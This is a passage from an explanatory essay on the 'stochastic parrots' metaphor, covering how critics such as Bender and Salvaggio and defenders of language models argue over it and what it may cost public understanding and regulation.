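*Stochastic flock*, a 2026 post on the blog Making Science Public, makes a related argument about groups of agents. It suggests that users of a single model trust a black box, while users of many interacting agents trust a "black cloud" and may mistake its complexity for understanding. This is plausible, but the post offers no measurements. Agents could also make people more cautious, for instance if one agent is assigned to report another's mistakes.

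### What the drift costs the critics

After defending the parrot metaphor to a room of AI agent designers in San Francisco, Salvaggio wrote in Cybernetic Forests that once people hear "stochastic parrots", "they often just stop listening". This is one person's impression of one talk, and the audience had professional reasons to dislike the phrase. Bender blames the hostility partly on misogyny, and Salvaggio agrees that the amount of anger at a metaphor from a paper written by women is suspicious. If they are right, a different metaphor might not have fared much better.

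Salvaggio's own article met the same reaction from the other side. He had written it partly to show that Bender's work was still relevant, but she wrote that when she first saw it, she didn't get past the opening sentence, which begins "AI technology is advancing".

He argues that critics don't need to say that language models are useless. A system that didn't work wouldn't threaten anyone's job, and one that nobody used would consume little energy. He sees no point in trying to convince programmers that Claude Code doesn't work if they find it useful and are willing to hear about the harm it does to the environment.

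This is sensible advice, but Salvaggio goes too far when he says that expert criticism "never" depended on uselessness. He is right about the parrots paper, which predicted that models would keep improving on benchmarks, but less so about Bender and Hanna, who have written that chatbots can't do the range of things their makers say they can. Salvaggio says he hadn't read their book when he wrote the article. Usefulness also affects how serious some of the drawbacks are, as Lissack's point about benefits implies. Using 50 watt-hours is harder to justify for a program that nobody needed than for one that saves a day's work.

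### What it costs everyone else

Kempt and Lavie worry that people who know little about AI and take the parrot literally might underestimate what the models can do, and so be less prepared for the risks. These people might also see less need to regulate a machine they think only repeats words. A person who thinks a chatbot can only repeat stock phrases may not expect it to write a convincing fraudulent email addressed to them by name.

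Kempt and Lavie offer no data for this, and there is some evidence that the paper had the opposite effect. In January 2021, Goldberg complained that people were already responding to it by calling for limits on the size of language models. The question in the paper's title, rather than the parrot image, seems to have prompted those calls, so they don't show what effect the image has by itself. To test that, researchers could describe the same chatbot to two randomly assigned groups, calling it a stochastic parrot for only one of them, and then ask both groups what it can do and whether the government should regulate it.

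The phrase also causes trouble for people who defend language models. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* complains that the phrase keeps coming back in debates even after someone has refuted the claim at issue. Someone who has just shown that models don't copy their training text may then have to argue about whether models are conscious.

Defenders of AI can also reject too much of the paper. Salvaggio's article was a reply to Dan Kagan-Kans, who had argued that much of the intellectual left considers questions about AI's abilities "settled" because of the parrot idea. Kagan-Kans has a fair complaint about people who use the phrase to avoid looking at what the systems can do. But a reader who concludes that the whole paper has failed will also dismiss its advice to document training data and measure energy use.
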